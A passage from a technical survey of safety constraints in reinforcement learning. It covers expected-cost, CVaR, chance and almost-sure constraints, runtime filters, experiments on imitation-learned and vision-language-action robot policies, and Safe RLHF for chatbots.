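where x⁺ means the larger of x and 0. This integral adds up the quantiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Compared with the human driver, the van scores 0.999 out of a possible 1, because it improves on 99.9% of trips and its collisions subtract nothing. As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, a high score does not certify dominance. They also allow weights on the quantiles. A weight on only the worst 0.1% would give the van a score of zero.

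### A price on average cost

For an expected constraint, engineers usually replace the limit with a price. If R is the reward from an episode, they look for the policy that maximizes

E[R] − λ(E[C] − L).

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each point of mean cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which rises when the mean cost is above the limit L and falls when it is below.

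For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of this expression is at least as large as the best reward under the constraint, because the second term doesn't lower the value of a policy that respects the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this maximum smallest. If the smallest maximum equals the best constrained reward, the problem has no *duality gap*. Constrained Markov decision processes are the standard model of sequential decisions with limits on mean cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits a 1999 book by Eitan Altman with the result that they have no duality gap.

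Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). Mean reward and mean cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, and the average of any two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. The achievable pairs of mean cost and mean reward therefore form a convex set, and a line with slope λ touches that set at the constrained optimum.

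The result concerns the best value and does not always identify the policy that achieves it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy. The left-or-right problem from the first section is an extreme case, because at λ = 1 the reward and damage from each step cancel. Every policy then has the same penalized score of 5, even those whose mean damage is far above the limit of 5.

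Slater's condition also keeps the optimal multiplier λ finite. A lemma in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows that if mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy's mean cost is φ below the limit, the optimal λ is at most 1/φ.

### Optimizing the tail

CVaR seems to require engineers to find the worst episodes before they can average them. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed that step with the formula

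CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[(C − t)⁺]/α }.

The best t is the value at risk. For the worst 1% of the van's trips, t = 0 gives the minimum, 1/0.01 = 100, while t = 10 gives 10 + 0.99/0.01 = 109. Engineers can treat t as one more parameter and adjust it together with the policy.

The formula comes from finance, where the investor's choice does not change the distribution of market returns and the problem is convex if losses are convex in the portfolio. A neural network policy's actions do change which episodes occur, and its training problem is not convex, so training may end at a local optimum. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses Lagrange multipliers to handle CVaR and chance constraints, and its chance-constrained version assumes that some policy is strictly within the limit.

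Chance constraints have a different difficulty. The violation indicator equals 1 if C exceeds L and 0 otherwise, so a small change in cost usually doesn't change it, and training gets no gradient. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex, nondecreasing and nonnegative function ψ that equals 1 at zero and is larger above it. For any scale t > 0,

P(C > L) ≤ E[ψ((C − L)/t)].

Keeping the right side at or below α therefore enforces the chance constraint. They show that ψ(z) = (1 + z)⁺ gives the tightest bound of this kind. Multiplying the condition by t and writing s = L − t gives E[(C − s)⁺] ≤ α(L − s), which rearranges to

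s + E[(C − s)⁺]/α ≤ L.

The left side is the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so the CVaR constraint is the tightest convex substitute for a chance constraint when the scale is chosen optimally. An exponential ψ gives the entropic condition instead. Entesari and Fazlyab use the tightest ψ with a fixed scale in their main experiments. Their condition implies that the worst 5% of safety examples lose at most 0.1 nats of log-likelihood on average.

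Another method samples N disturbances and requires the limit to hold for all of them. If the constraints are convex in n decision variables, a theorem that Nemirovski and Shapiro cite guarantees the chance constraint with probability 1 − δ when N is at least

(2n/α) log(12/α) + (2/α) log(2/δ) + 2n.

With 200 variables and α = δ = 1%, the theorem's sample size is 285,063, and it grows at least in proportion to 1/α. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their constraints are not convex in the weights.

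Multipliers can still work for chance constraints. The probability of a catastrophe is the mean of the violation indicator, so if the state includes the cost so far, a chance constraint is an ordinary constraint on the expected value of a different cost. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves a zero duality gap for a class of continuous-time control problems, under assumptions that include a version of Slater's condition.

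### Rectified costs

If costs can be negative, good episodes can offset bad ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above 0 is unsafe. Their mean is −2.5, so the pair satisfies a constraint that the expected cost be at most 0. Rectifying the costs (replacing negative values with 0) before averaging gives a mean of 2.5, which violates the constraint. A nonnegative cost with a mean of zero is zero with probability one, so requiring a mean rectified cost of zero is equivalent to an almost-sure safety constraint.

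*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead takes the mean before rectifying it, so its penalty for the same two responses is zero. The paper states that its method enforces safety only in expectation, and argues that constraining each response would lead to brittle optimization of the largest violation.

A mean rectified cost cannot be below zero, so no policy can satisfy Slater's condition, and the bound of 1/φ on the multiplier λ no longer applies. With a KL penalty, λ would have to grow without limit. By the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section, λ scales the probability of an unsafe response with cost c, relative to safe responses, by e^(−λc/β). For β = 0.1, λ = 10 and c = 1, this factor is e^(−100), so the response's probability is negligible in practice if the cost model recognizes it as unsafe.

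### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce an almost-sure constraint by changing what the policy can observe. They add the remaining safety budget z to the state. It starts at the limit d, and after a step with cost l_t it becomes

z_(t+1) = (z_t − l_t)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. With no discounting, each cost is simply subtracted. If the budget falls below zero, the task cost becomes infinite. Because safety costs are nonnegative, an overspent budget can never recover, so checking it at every step is equivalent to checking the total.

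A van has three road segments left and a budget of one harsh braking, without discounting. On each segment it can drive slowly and never brake harshly, or drive fast, which saves a minute but causes one harsh braking with probability 1/2. The table gives the best choice and the expected minutes saved from that point on.

| Remaining budget | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, 1.75 | Fast, 1.5 | Fast, 1 |
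| 0 | Does not occur | Slow, 0 | Slow, 0 |

The calculation works backward from segment 3. There, with a budget of 1, driving fast saves a minute and cannot overspend. With a budget of 0, driving fast would overspend half the time, and the infinite penalty rules it out. On segment 2 with a budget of 1, driving fast saves a minute and has a one-half chance of leaving the budget intact, so the expected total saving is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 minutes. On segment 1, it is 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 minutes.

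A policy that depends only on the current segment can drive fast on just one segment, because two fast segments could both end in harsh braking. This saves 1 minute. If the same limit applied to the average number of harsh brakings per trip instead, a van could drive fast with probability 2/3 on every segment. It would save 2 minutes on average but brake harshly more than once on 26% of trips.

Training algorithms cannot work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a finite penalty. They prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. With any fixed penalty, however, the constraint again applies only to the average. If driving fast overspent the budget only once in a million segments, a penalty of 1,000 minutes would add just 0.001 minutes to the average cost, and the van's optimal policy would be to drive fast. In one simulated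 task, raising the penalty to 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical issues.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies budget tracking to a chatbot while it writes. The state is the text so far plus the remaining budget, and each new token may use up some of the budget. A chatbot has an advantage over a van because adding a token changes the text in a completely predictable way, so the system can choose a safe continuation with certainty if one exists. But the method needs a cost model that can also judge unfinished responses.

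### What strictness costs

An almost-sure constraint may have no solution. Suppose gusts of wind push a van sideways by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, and the van is 50 centimeters from each edge of its lane. The probability that a gust pushes it out of the lane is about one in 1.7 million. Widening the lane lowers this probability but never makes it zero, because a normal distribution has no maximum. No lane is therefore wide enough to meet the almost-sure constraint, although the chance constraint is easy to meet. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe chance constraints as a compromise for cases like this.

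Tracking the budget does not by itself guarantee that every episode stays within it. Sootla and colleagues' theorem applies only if some optimal policy has a finite expected cost under the infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. If every policy has a positive probability of exceeding it, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the objective can't distinguish careful driving of a van from reckless driving. Engineers can assume a maximum strength for the wind gusts the van faces, but the guarantee then holds only for gusts up to that maximum.

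Lagrange multipliers can also fail to find the best policy that satisfies a constraint. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study limits on the largest cost at any single step. In their example, an agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and leads to the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may not exceed 0.4. If the agent stops with the same probability at every step, the best permitted probability is 0.2, with a return of about 25.7. The dual problem gives 64.8 at a multiplier of 152 (the paper has −152, a sign error that does not affect the gap between the two values). Two policies tie at that multiplier, and neither is the constrained optimum. One never stops, which earns 80 but breaks the limit, and the other stops immediately, which earns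 4.

The gap depends on what the policy can remember. An agent that decides once, either to continue forever (with probability 0.8) or to stop immediately, has an expected peak of 0.4 and earns exactly 64.8. Under either policy, 80% of episodes have a peak of 0.5, so a limit on the *expected* peak is still a limit on an average. An almost-sure limit of 0.4 would require the agent to stop immediately and earn 4.

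Tail constraints also make training noisy, because only episodes with a cost above t contribute to E[(C − t)⁺]. With α = 1% and 1,000 episodes per training step, about ten episodes determine the tail part of the gradient. With 100 episodes, the CVaR estimate is the cost of the worst episode. For the van, that is 0 in about 90% of batches and 1,000 in the rest, while the true CVaR is 100. Most training steps therefore contain no information about collisions. Larger batches help, but very small tolerances also require knowing the shape of the tail. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 "meaningless" without that knowledge.

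A safe substitute for a chance constraint, such as a CVaR limit, can also reject acceptable policies. If every available van had a collision on 0.05% of trips, all of them would satisfy a chance constraint with a tolerance of 1%. Their CVaR over the worst 1% would be 50, so a CVaR limit of 10 would reject them all. For collisions, the chance constraint may be too lenient, but if the excess costs are minor, the stricter rule can block a useful system.

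### Constraints over a set of models

A robust expected constraint keeps the average cost within a limit L under every model P in 𝒫, a set of possible models of how the environment responds: max_{P∈𝒫} E_P[C] ≤ L. A worst-case constraint on each episode replaces the average cost E_P[C] with the largest cost that any allowed disturbance can produce.

Ma and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability in which the robust expected constraint has a duality gap. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that the gap arises because the worst model can change with the policy, so the relevant occupancy measures no longer form a convex set. The usual guarantee for multiplier methods no longer applies, though Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not prove these methods will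 fail to converge.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid multipliers by minimizing whichever is larger, the task cost divided by a constant β or the amount by which the peak-cost measure exceeds its limit. If β is large, the excess is the larger of the two for any policy that clearly breaks the limit, so training reduces the violation first. With task costs between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 10,000.

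Many robust methods choose the worst-case model separately for each state and action to keep the calculation manageable. For a van, this can mean planning for ice, then weak brakes, then a strong crosswind, even if these conditions never occur together. The policy may therefore drive far too slowly. Linking the uncertainties would be more realistic, but evaluating a policy would then be NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known.

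### Runtime safety filters

A runtime filter leaves the trained policy alone and changes an action only when the action would break a safety condition. One common type uses a *control barrier function* h, which is at least zero in safe states. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κh.

The safety margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If a van should stop at least 2 meters from an obstacle at distance x, then h = x − 2, and the van's speed may not exceed κ(x − 2). With κ = 0.5 per second, the maximum speed is 10 meters per second when the obstacle is 22 meters away and 1 meter per second when it is 4 meters away. If the policy proposes 8 meters per second at 4 meters, the filter reduces the speed to 1 meter per second.

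This guarantee depends on the road, the sensor and the obstacle's motion, but not on the demonstrations or the reward model. Following the rule at 10 meters per second requires braking at 5 meters per second squared, which is possible on a dry road but not on ice. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 meters, the van reaches the obstacle while the filter still measures a positive margin. If the obstacle is moving, the calculation must include its speed, so the filter needs an upper bound on that speed.

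*Reachability analysis* takes these limits into account by computing which states still allow an escape from the worst disturbance in a set. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that barrier functions often require known dynamics or lead to overly conservative behavior, while reachability analysis is computationally expensive. A table with 100 values for each of six state variables has a trillion entries. Ma and colleagues also review *shields*, which enforce a formal specification while the system runs, and predictive filters, which use a model to look ahead. All of these methods need some way to predict what an action will do.

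Entesari and Fazlyab apply the barrier condition to a language model's weights during fine-tuning. If an ordinary training step would bring the model too close to its limit on the safety examples, they replace it with the nearest step that satisfies the condition. The guarantee requires exact gradients, so they suggest a buffer against gradient errors from small batches. The filter works only during training and does not check responses after release. A runtime filter for a chatbot would need a function like h for harmful advice, which engineers would have to learn from examples because no physical law provides it.

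### The constraints compared

| Constraint | What it forbids | What it still permits | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | A mean cost above L | Costs of any size, if rare enough | The cost of representative episodes |
| CVaR | A mean above L in the worst fraction α | Extreme costs in a small part of that fraction | The size of costs in the tail |
| Entropic risk | An exponentially weighted average above L | Very rare catastrophes, depending on b | The size of costs, and that their tail is light |
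| Chance | Catastrophes in more than a fraction α of episodes | Catastrophes of any size within that fraction | Which episodes are catastrophes, and how often they occur |
| Stochastic dominance | Exceeding any cost level more often than the reference policy | The reference policy's own rate of catastrophes | Both cost distributions, including their tails |
| Almost-sure | Any positive probability of a catastrophe | A cost of L in every episode | Which outcomes are possible after each action |
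| Robust expected | A mean above L under any model in the set | Rare catastrophes under every model | A set of models that includes the real system |
| Worst-case | A catastrophe under any disturbance in U | Any cost under disturbances outside U | The system's dynamics and the limits of U |

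## Experiments with simulated and physical robots

In a simulator, researchers can run one policy for thousands of episodes, record the cost of each, and compare the highest-cost episodes with the demonstrator's. But robot learning researchers often test a policy on only 50 to 300 episodes, which is enough to study failures that happen in one episode in ten, but not in one in a million.

### The cost tails of GAIL policies

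In 2017, Santara and colleagues asked whether GAIL, which brings a policy's average visit frequencies close to the demonstrator's, also reproduces the demonstrator's worst episodes. They used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo; each task has an arm reach for a target or a simulated body run, hop or walk. The demonstrators were neural networks that Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's built-in reward, and the recordings contained 18 to 240 episodes per task.

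Their method, RAIL, adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. The learner has no access to the true cost, so RAIL computes a substitute from the output of GAIL's classifier, sums it over each episode, and penalizes the mean of these totals over the worst 10% of episodes. Santara and colleagues used the true cost for testing, which is the negative of the task's reward. The table gives the mean true cost of the worst 10% of test episodes (lower is better).

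| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL's mean cost over its worst 10% of episodes was higher than the demonstrator's on four of the five tasks, and RAIL's was lower than GAIL's on all five. But each figure comes from 50 test episodes, so the worst 10% is only five episodes. On Walker, where GAIL did better than the demonstrator on this measure, a single fall could explain the difference. Nine-tenths of the demonstrator's episodes had a cost of about −5,400 or lower. If an early fall has a cost near zero, one more fall among the worst five episodes raises their mean by about 1,080, close to the 1,049 gap between the demonstrator and GAIL.

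The gap on Humanoid is too large to result from a single fall, and the failures were not rare. About a tenth of GAIL's episodes had a cost above −2,641, while nine-tenths of the demonstrator's had a cost of −9,840 or lower. Anyone who watched a few dozen episodes of the GAIL policy would probably have seen it fail.

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code a year later and did not find such poor tails. This did not surprise them, because these tasks respond deterministically to each action, so only the policy adds randomness. They also found what looked like an error in one of RAIL's published gradient formulas. The 2017 results are therefore weak evidence about how large the gap in the tail usually is.

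### From two statistics to the whole distribution

Lacotte and colleagues also objected that RAIL compares the learner's tail cost with the demonstrator's average cost, and so ignores how much risk the demonstrator takes. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, minimizes mean cost while keeping the learner's CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. Because the true cost is unknown, an adversary chooses the cost function that makes the learner's combination of mean and CVaR worst relative to the demonstrator's.

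The experiments used tasks with added randomness. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a push in one direction had a random strength between zero and eight times the normal force a fifth of the time. Each method received 100 demonstrations and trained from ten random starting points. Each of the last 100 policies from every training run then ran for 300 test episodes.

The demonstrator's mean cost was −333 over all episodes and −294 over its worst 30%. GAIL's mean was −296, 37 points worse than the demonstrator's, but its worst 30% averaged −109, 185 points worse. RAIL reduced the gap in the worst 30% to 131 points, and risk-sensitive GAIL reduced it to 86. On a noisy version of Walker, the two risk-sensitive methods again did better than GAIL in their worst episodes, but the difference between them was smaller than its uncertainty. On a pendulum task, all three methods were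 far worse than the demonstrator even on average.

Risk-sensitive GAIL had a clearer advantage when Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the ten best of the last 100 policies. But they selected those policies using the true cost, which a designer who needs imitation learning usually does not have. The worst 30% of episodes is also an even less extreme tail than the one in the 2017 study.

Lazzati and Metelli criticize both methods on two grounds. Many distributions have the same mean and the same CVaR at one level, so matching these two numbers copies only a small part of a demonstrator's attitude to risk. Both methods also train policies that depend only on the current state, and such policies may be unable to reproduce the returns of a demonstrator who reacts to earlier events.

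Their alternative is to match the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns, with a policy that also keeps track of the reward so far. If the reward function is known, their algorithm RS-BC works as follows:

1. It rounds every reward to a multiple of a small number θ, so that the running total can take only a limited number of values.
2. For each combination of step, state and running total, it counts how often the demonstrator took each action.
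3. It takes actions with those frequencies. In a combination that the recordings do not contain, it picks an action at random.

In a task with H steps, S states and A actions, the rounding adds at most Hθ to the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that RS-BC gets within a distance ε, with probability 1 − δ, from a number of demonstrations that grows no faster than

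S H⁶ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³,

apart from logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, RS-KT, needs to know how the environment responds to each action. It uses the recordings only to estimate the distribution of returns, then finds the policy with the closest distribution by linear programming. It needs on the order of H² ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, however many states and actions there are.

If the distance is ε, the CVaRs over the worst fraction α of episodes differ by at most ε/α, so ε must shrink in proportion to α to guarantee the same accuracy. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% of episodes therefore multiplies the sufficient number of demonstrations by 10,000 for RS-KT and by a million for RS-BC.

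The numerical tests used 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The demonstrators' actions depended on the past. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average distance was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.068 for behavior cloning, which had hardly improved since 1,000 demonstrations. RS-BC matched the demonstrators closely overall, but for the worst 0.1% of episodes the bound ε/α is 5, the full range of possible returns.

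When the demonstrator did not use memory, RS-BC, which does, had a slightly larger error than behavior cloning at every dataset size. In problems with 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's error stayed near 0.17 even with 10,000 demonstrations, while RS-KT's estimate of the return distribution was within 0.008. Both algorithms need a finite list of states, so neither applies directly to a robot that relies on camera images. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough when the reward is unknown and the dynamics are known. They have no practical algorithm for that case.

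### Driving with a penalty for collisions

Engineers who know which outcomes are bad can specify them directly instead of inferring them from demonstrations. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. They used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, maximizes a weighted sum of the log-likelihood of the recorded actions and a simple reward. The reward is zero when the car is at least a meter from other vehicles and at least a meter inside the edge of the road, and it falls as the car gets closer to either. This penalty has a fixed weight, so the method trades off the average penalty against imitation but sets no limit on the penalty.

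To find difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss when driving the segment in simulation. They compared BC-SAC with behavior cloning, MGAIL (a method related to GAIL that also trains in simulation) and SAC, which learns from the reward alone. A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at least once. The table shows failure rates after training on the most difficult 10% of segments.

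| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Distance covered, as a share of the demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. In one example, MGAIL hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room. On the general test set, MGAIL failed less often, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The difference was larger when both methods trained on the full dataset, with failure rates of 2.48% for MGAIL and 3.35% for BC-SAC.

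Part of the improvement on hard segments came from the choice of data. Behavior cloning, which had no penalty for collisions, failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on all the data and 5.79% when trained on the most difficult tenth. Which errors cloning removes depends on each situation's share of the data.

The simulator also affected the comparison. Other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car, so a car that drove more slowly than the recording could be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another road user ran into the car because the car had departed from the recording. Some of BC-SAC's failures might not have happened among drivers who could brake. MGAIL clipped objects 16 times, compared with 8 for BC-SAC, and left the road 8 times, compared with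 2. The absolute failure rates are also far higher than those in road crash records, since 2.45% of 10-second segments is about one failure every seven minutes.

### Robot models trained under a limit on mean cost

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one under an explicit constraint on expected cost, using Lagrange multipliers. A simulated household robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in scenes drawn from a collection of 150,000. The hazards included tight corners, obstacles that had moved out of view, fragile objects close together, a knife balanced on an edge, and a lit stove. Each violation added 1 to the cost.

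Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes for task success without safety constraints. The mean cost per episode fell from 12.4 with FLaRe to 1.9 with SafeVLA for finding objects, from 7.1 to 0.4 for picking them up, and from 43.4 to 8.1 for doing both. The sum of the three means fell by 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often on every task. They also report that their training eliminated high-risk actions and made incidents much less severe.

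Violations are counted in whole numbers, so a mean cost of 0.37 for picking up objects implies that at most 37% of those episodes contained a violation. The other two means are above 1, so they could reflect a violation in every episode or many violations in a few episodes.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a stricter measure of success, which requires the robot to reach its goal without a single violation. The table gives the share of episodes that meet this standard and the mean cost per episode, each calculated from 200 simulated episodes.

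| Simulated task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household navigation | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Small wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

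SafeVLA's mean cost for navigation is nearly the same in both papers, 1.85 and 1.82, but its success rate is 86.5% by Zhang and colleagues' measure and 59% by Tayal and Nambi's. The two teams ran separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in about a quarter of episodes the robot reached its goal and broke a rule on the way.

ShieldVLA is designed so that training doesn't have to weigh reward against cost in every situation. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the smallest safety margin that the robot can maintain from its current position. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere it uses only the critic and pushes the policy toward safer actions. This push gets stronger when the mean cost per episode exceeds a budget, so it still depends on an average. Nothing checks the robot's actions after training,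 and because the critic makes errors, Tayal and Nambi report safety as an empirical result.

One of their experiments shows that a change can increase both the number of clean episodes and the mean cost. They replaced the critic's graded danger scores with a binary collision signal. On the fetching task, clean successes rose from 49% to 60%, but the mean cost also rose, from 5.5 to 7.1. The better choice there depends on whether an engineer needs to limit mean cost or wants as many clean episodes as possible. On the wheeled robot and the arm, the binary signal cut the mean cost by more than half but also greatly reduced success.

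*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests ways of choosing among the actions of SafeVLA policies. It reports cost together with task completion and episode length, since an episode may have low cost only because it ended before the robot reached its goal.

Other projects apply the constraint in different places. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models under constraints on costs that a video model predicts, so the robot can learn from predicted accidents. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes reinforcement learning for treating safety as a soft objective, and instead adds a runtime filter without retraining the model.

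### Violations in successful episodes

Most robot models have no safety training. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models for violations that ordinary tests of task success ignore. Violations include contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimeters, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Of the 18 models tested on tabletop tasks, 16 had learned by supervised fine-tuning. Fifteen of the 18 succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but each of the fifteen broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56% of successful episodes contained a violation.

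Few of these violations would be catastrophes, and the rates depend on where the limits are set. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every model broke a rule, so either the task is hard to do without a violation or the rule is too strict for it. Like a chance constraint, a violation rate also doesn't measure the size of violations, so Fan and colleagues separately measured how far each episode went past the limit it broke by the most. The model with the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens (12.3% of episodes) had the worst average severity score.

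They then used the same rules for preference training. They built 607 pairs from 1,600 episodes by one model. In each pair, both episodes started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the model to prefer the safe episode raised the share of safe test episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Comparisons worked here because violations were common enough to produce hundreds of pairs.

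There is much less evidence from physical robots. Fan and colleagues used video to judge two kinds of violation by a small physical arm, and found that 4 of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 34%). Tayal and Nambi name tests on physical robots as a next step.

### What simulation can measure

In a simulator, researchers can measure the whole distribution of costs, including the size of the worst ones, without hurting anybody. Santara and colleagues plotted 250 episodes per policy on two of their tasks, and only computing time limits how many can be plotted. Researchers can also start every policy from the same positions, so that differences in cost come from the policies rather than the starting conditions.

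But the designers decide how often each condition occurs, and that can determine which policy looks safer. If a test mixes Waymo's general segments with segments from the hardest 1%, the failure rates in the table imply that BC-SAC has fewer failures than MGAIL only when more than 18% of the segments come from the hard set. The simulator provides the failure rate under each condition, but only records of real driving can show how common each condition is on the road. Lu and colleagues had no direct measure of how unusual a scene was, so they used predicted difficulty as a proxy for rarity. The proxy is imperfect, since BC-SAC failed slightly more often on the general set than on the hardest 1%, although the two sets also came from different periods.

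Changes in appearance raise the same problem. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colors and lighting for the wheeled robot, SafeVLA's mean cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. These figures measure how sensitive each policy is to the change, but not how often a home robot would encounter it.

Simulated contact forces can also be wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo calculates contact once per time step and smooths out brief impacts. In the tabletop episodes that broke a force limit, the force typically stayed above it for a single control step, so the simulator is least accurate for the impacts that determine whether an episode breaks the limit.

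Simulated training also has trouble with rare events. ShieldVLA's critic learns where danger begins from episodes that come close to it, and Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that these are hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare. Engineers can place a known hazard in the scene more often than it occurs in real life, as Zhang and colleagues did with stoves and knives.

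## Language model experiments on average and response-by-response safety constraints

A simulator can calculate the cost of a robot's episode from positions and forces. No such calculation exists for a chatbot's answer, so researchers train a cost model on people's judgments and use its scores. Chatbot safety figures therefore depend on who or what judged the answers as well as on how the chatbot was trained.

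### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. When raters make one overall choice between two answers, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters compare answers on helpfulness and harm separately. They also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or financial crime. Agreement between raters was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when they made one overall choice.

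The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model's training loss has two parts. One pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the less harmful one. The other pushes the costs of answers marked unsafe above zero and the costs of answers marked safe below it, so a positive cost means the model classifies an answer as unsafe.

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every response: maximize the mean reward, subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the chatbot can give. Because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the mean,

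E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d,

where d is a safety margin. They set d to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which they adjusted according to a running average of the cost.

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Raters labeled 53.08% of its responses to the test prompts as harmful at the start and 2.45% after three rounds of training. They also found the later answers more helpful. Seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and safety than the adjustable multiplier. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) likewise reports that separate labels for helpfulness and safety, combined with a Lagrange multiplier, worked better than a single preference label on several Llama models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*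 (2026) still limits mean cost, but does so while a chatbot generates its answers, without retraining it.

Researchers had written some of the test prompts to provoke harmful answers, so 2.45% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The result still shows that a limit on the mean can greatly reduce common failures.

### Compensation between prompts

In the example from Peng and colleagues, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. Their mean of −2.5 meets the limit of zero, even though the second response is unsafe. The multiplier then falls, so training gives more weight to reward. Under the weight that remains on cost, lowering the first cost from −10 to −16 counts as much as lowering the second from 5 to −1, although only the second change makes an unsafe response safe.

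A margin helps only partly, because an average limit of −3 would reject this pair but accept costs of −11 and 5. Peng and colleagues call the problem *safety compensation*, because an overly cautious answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

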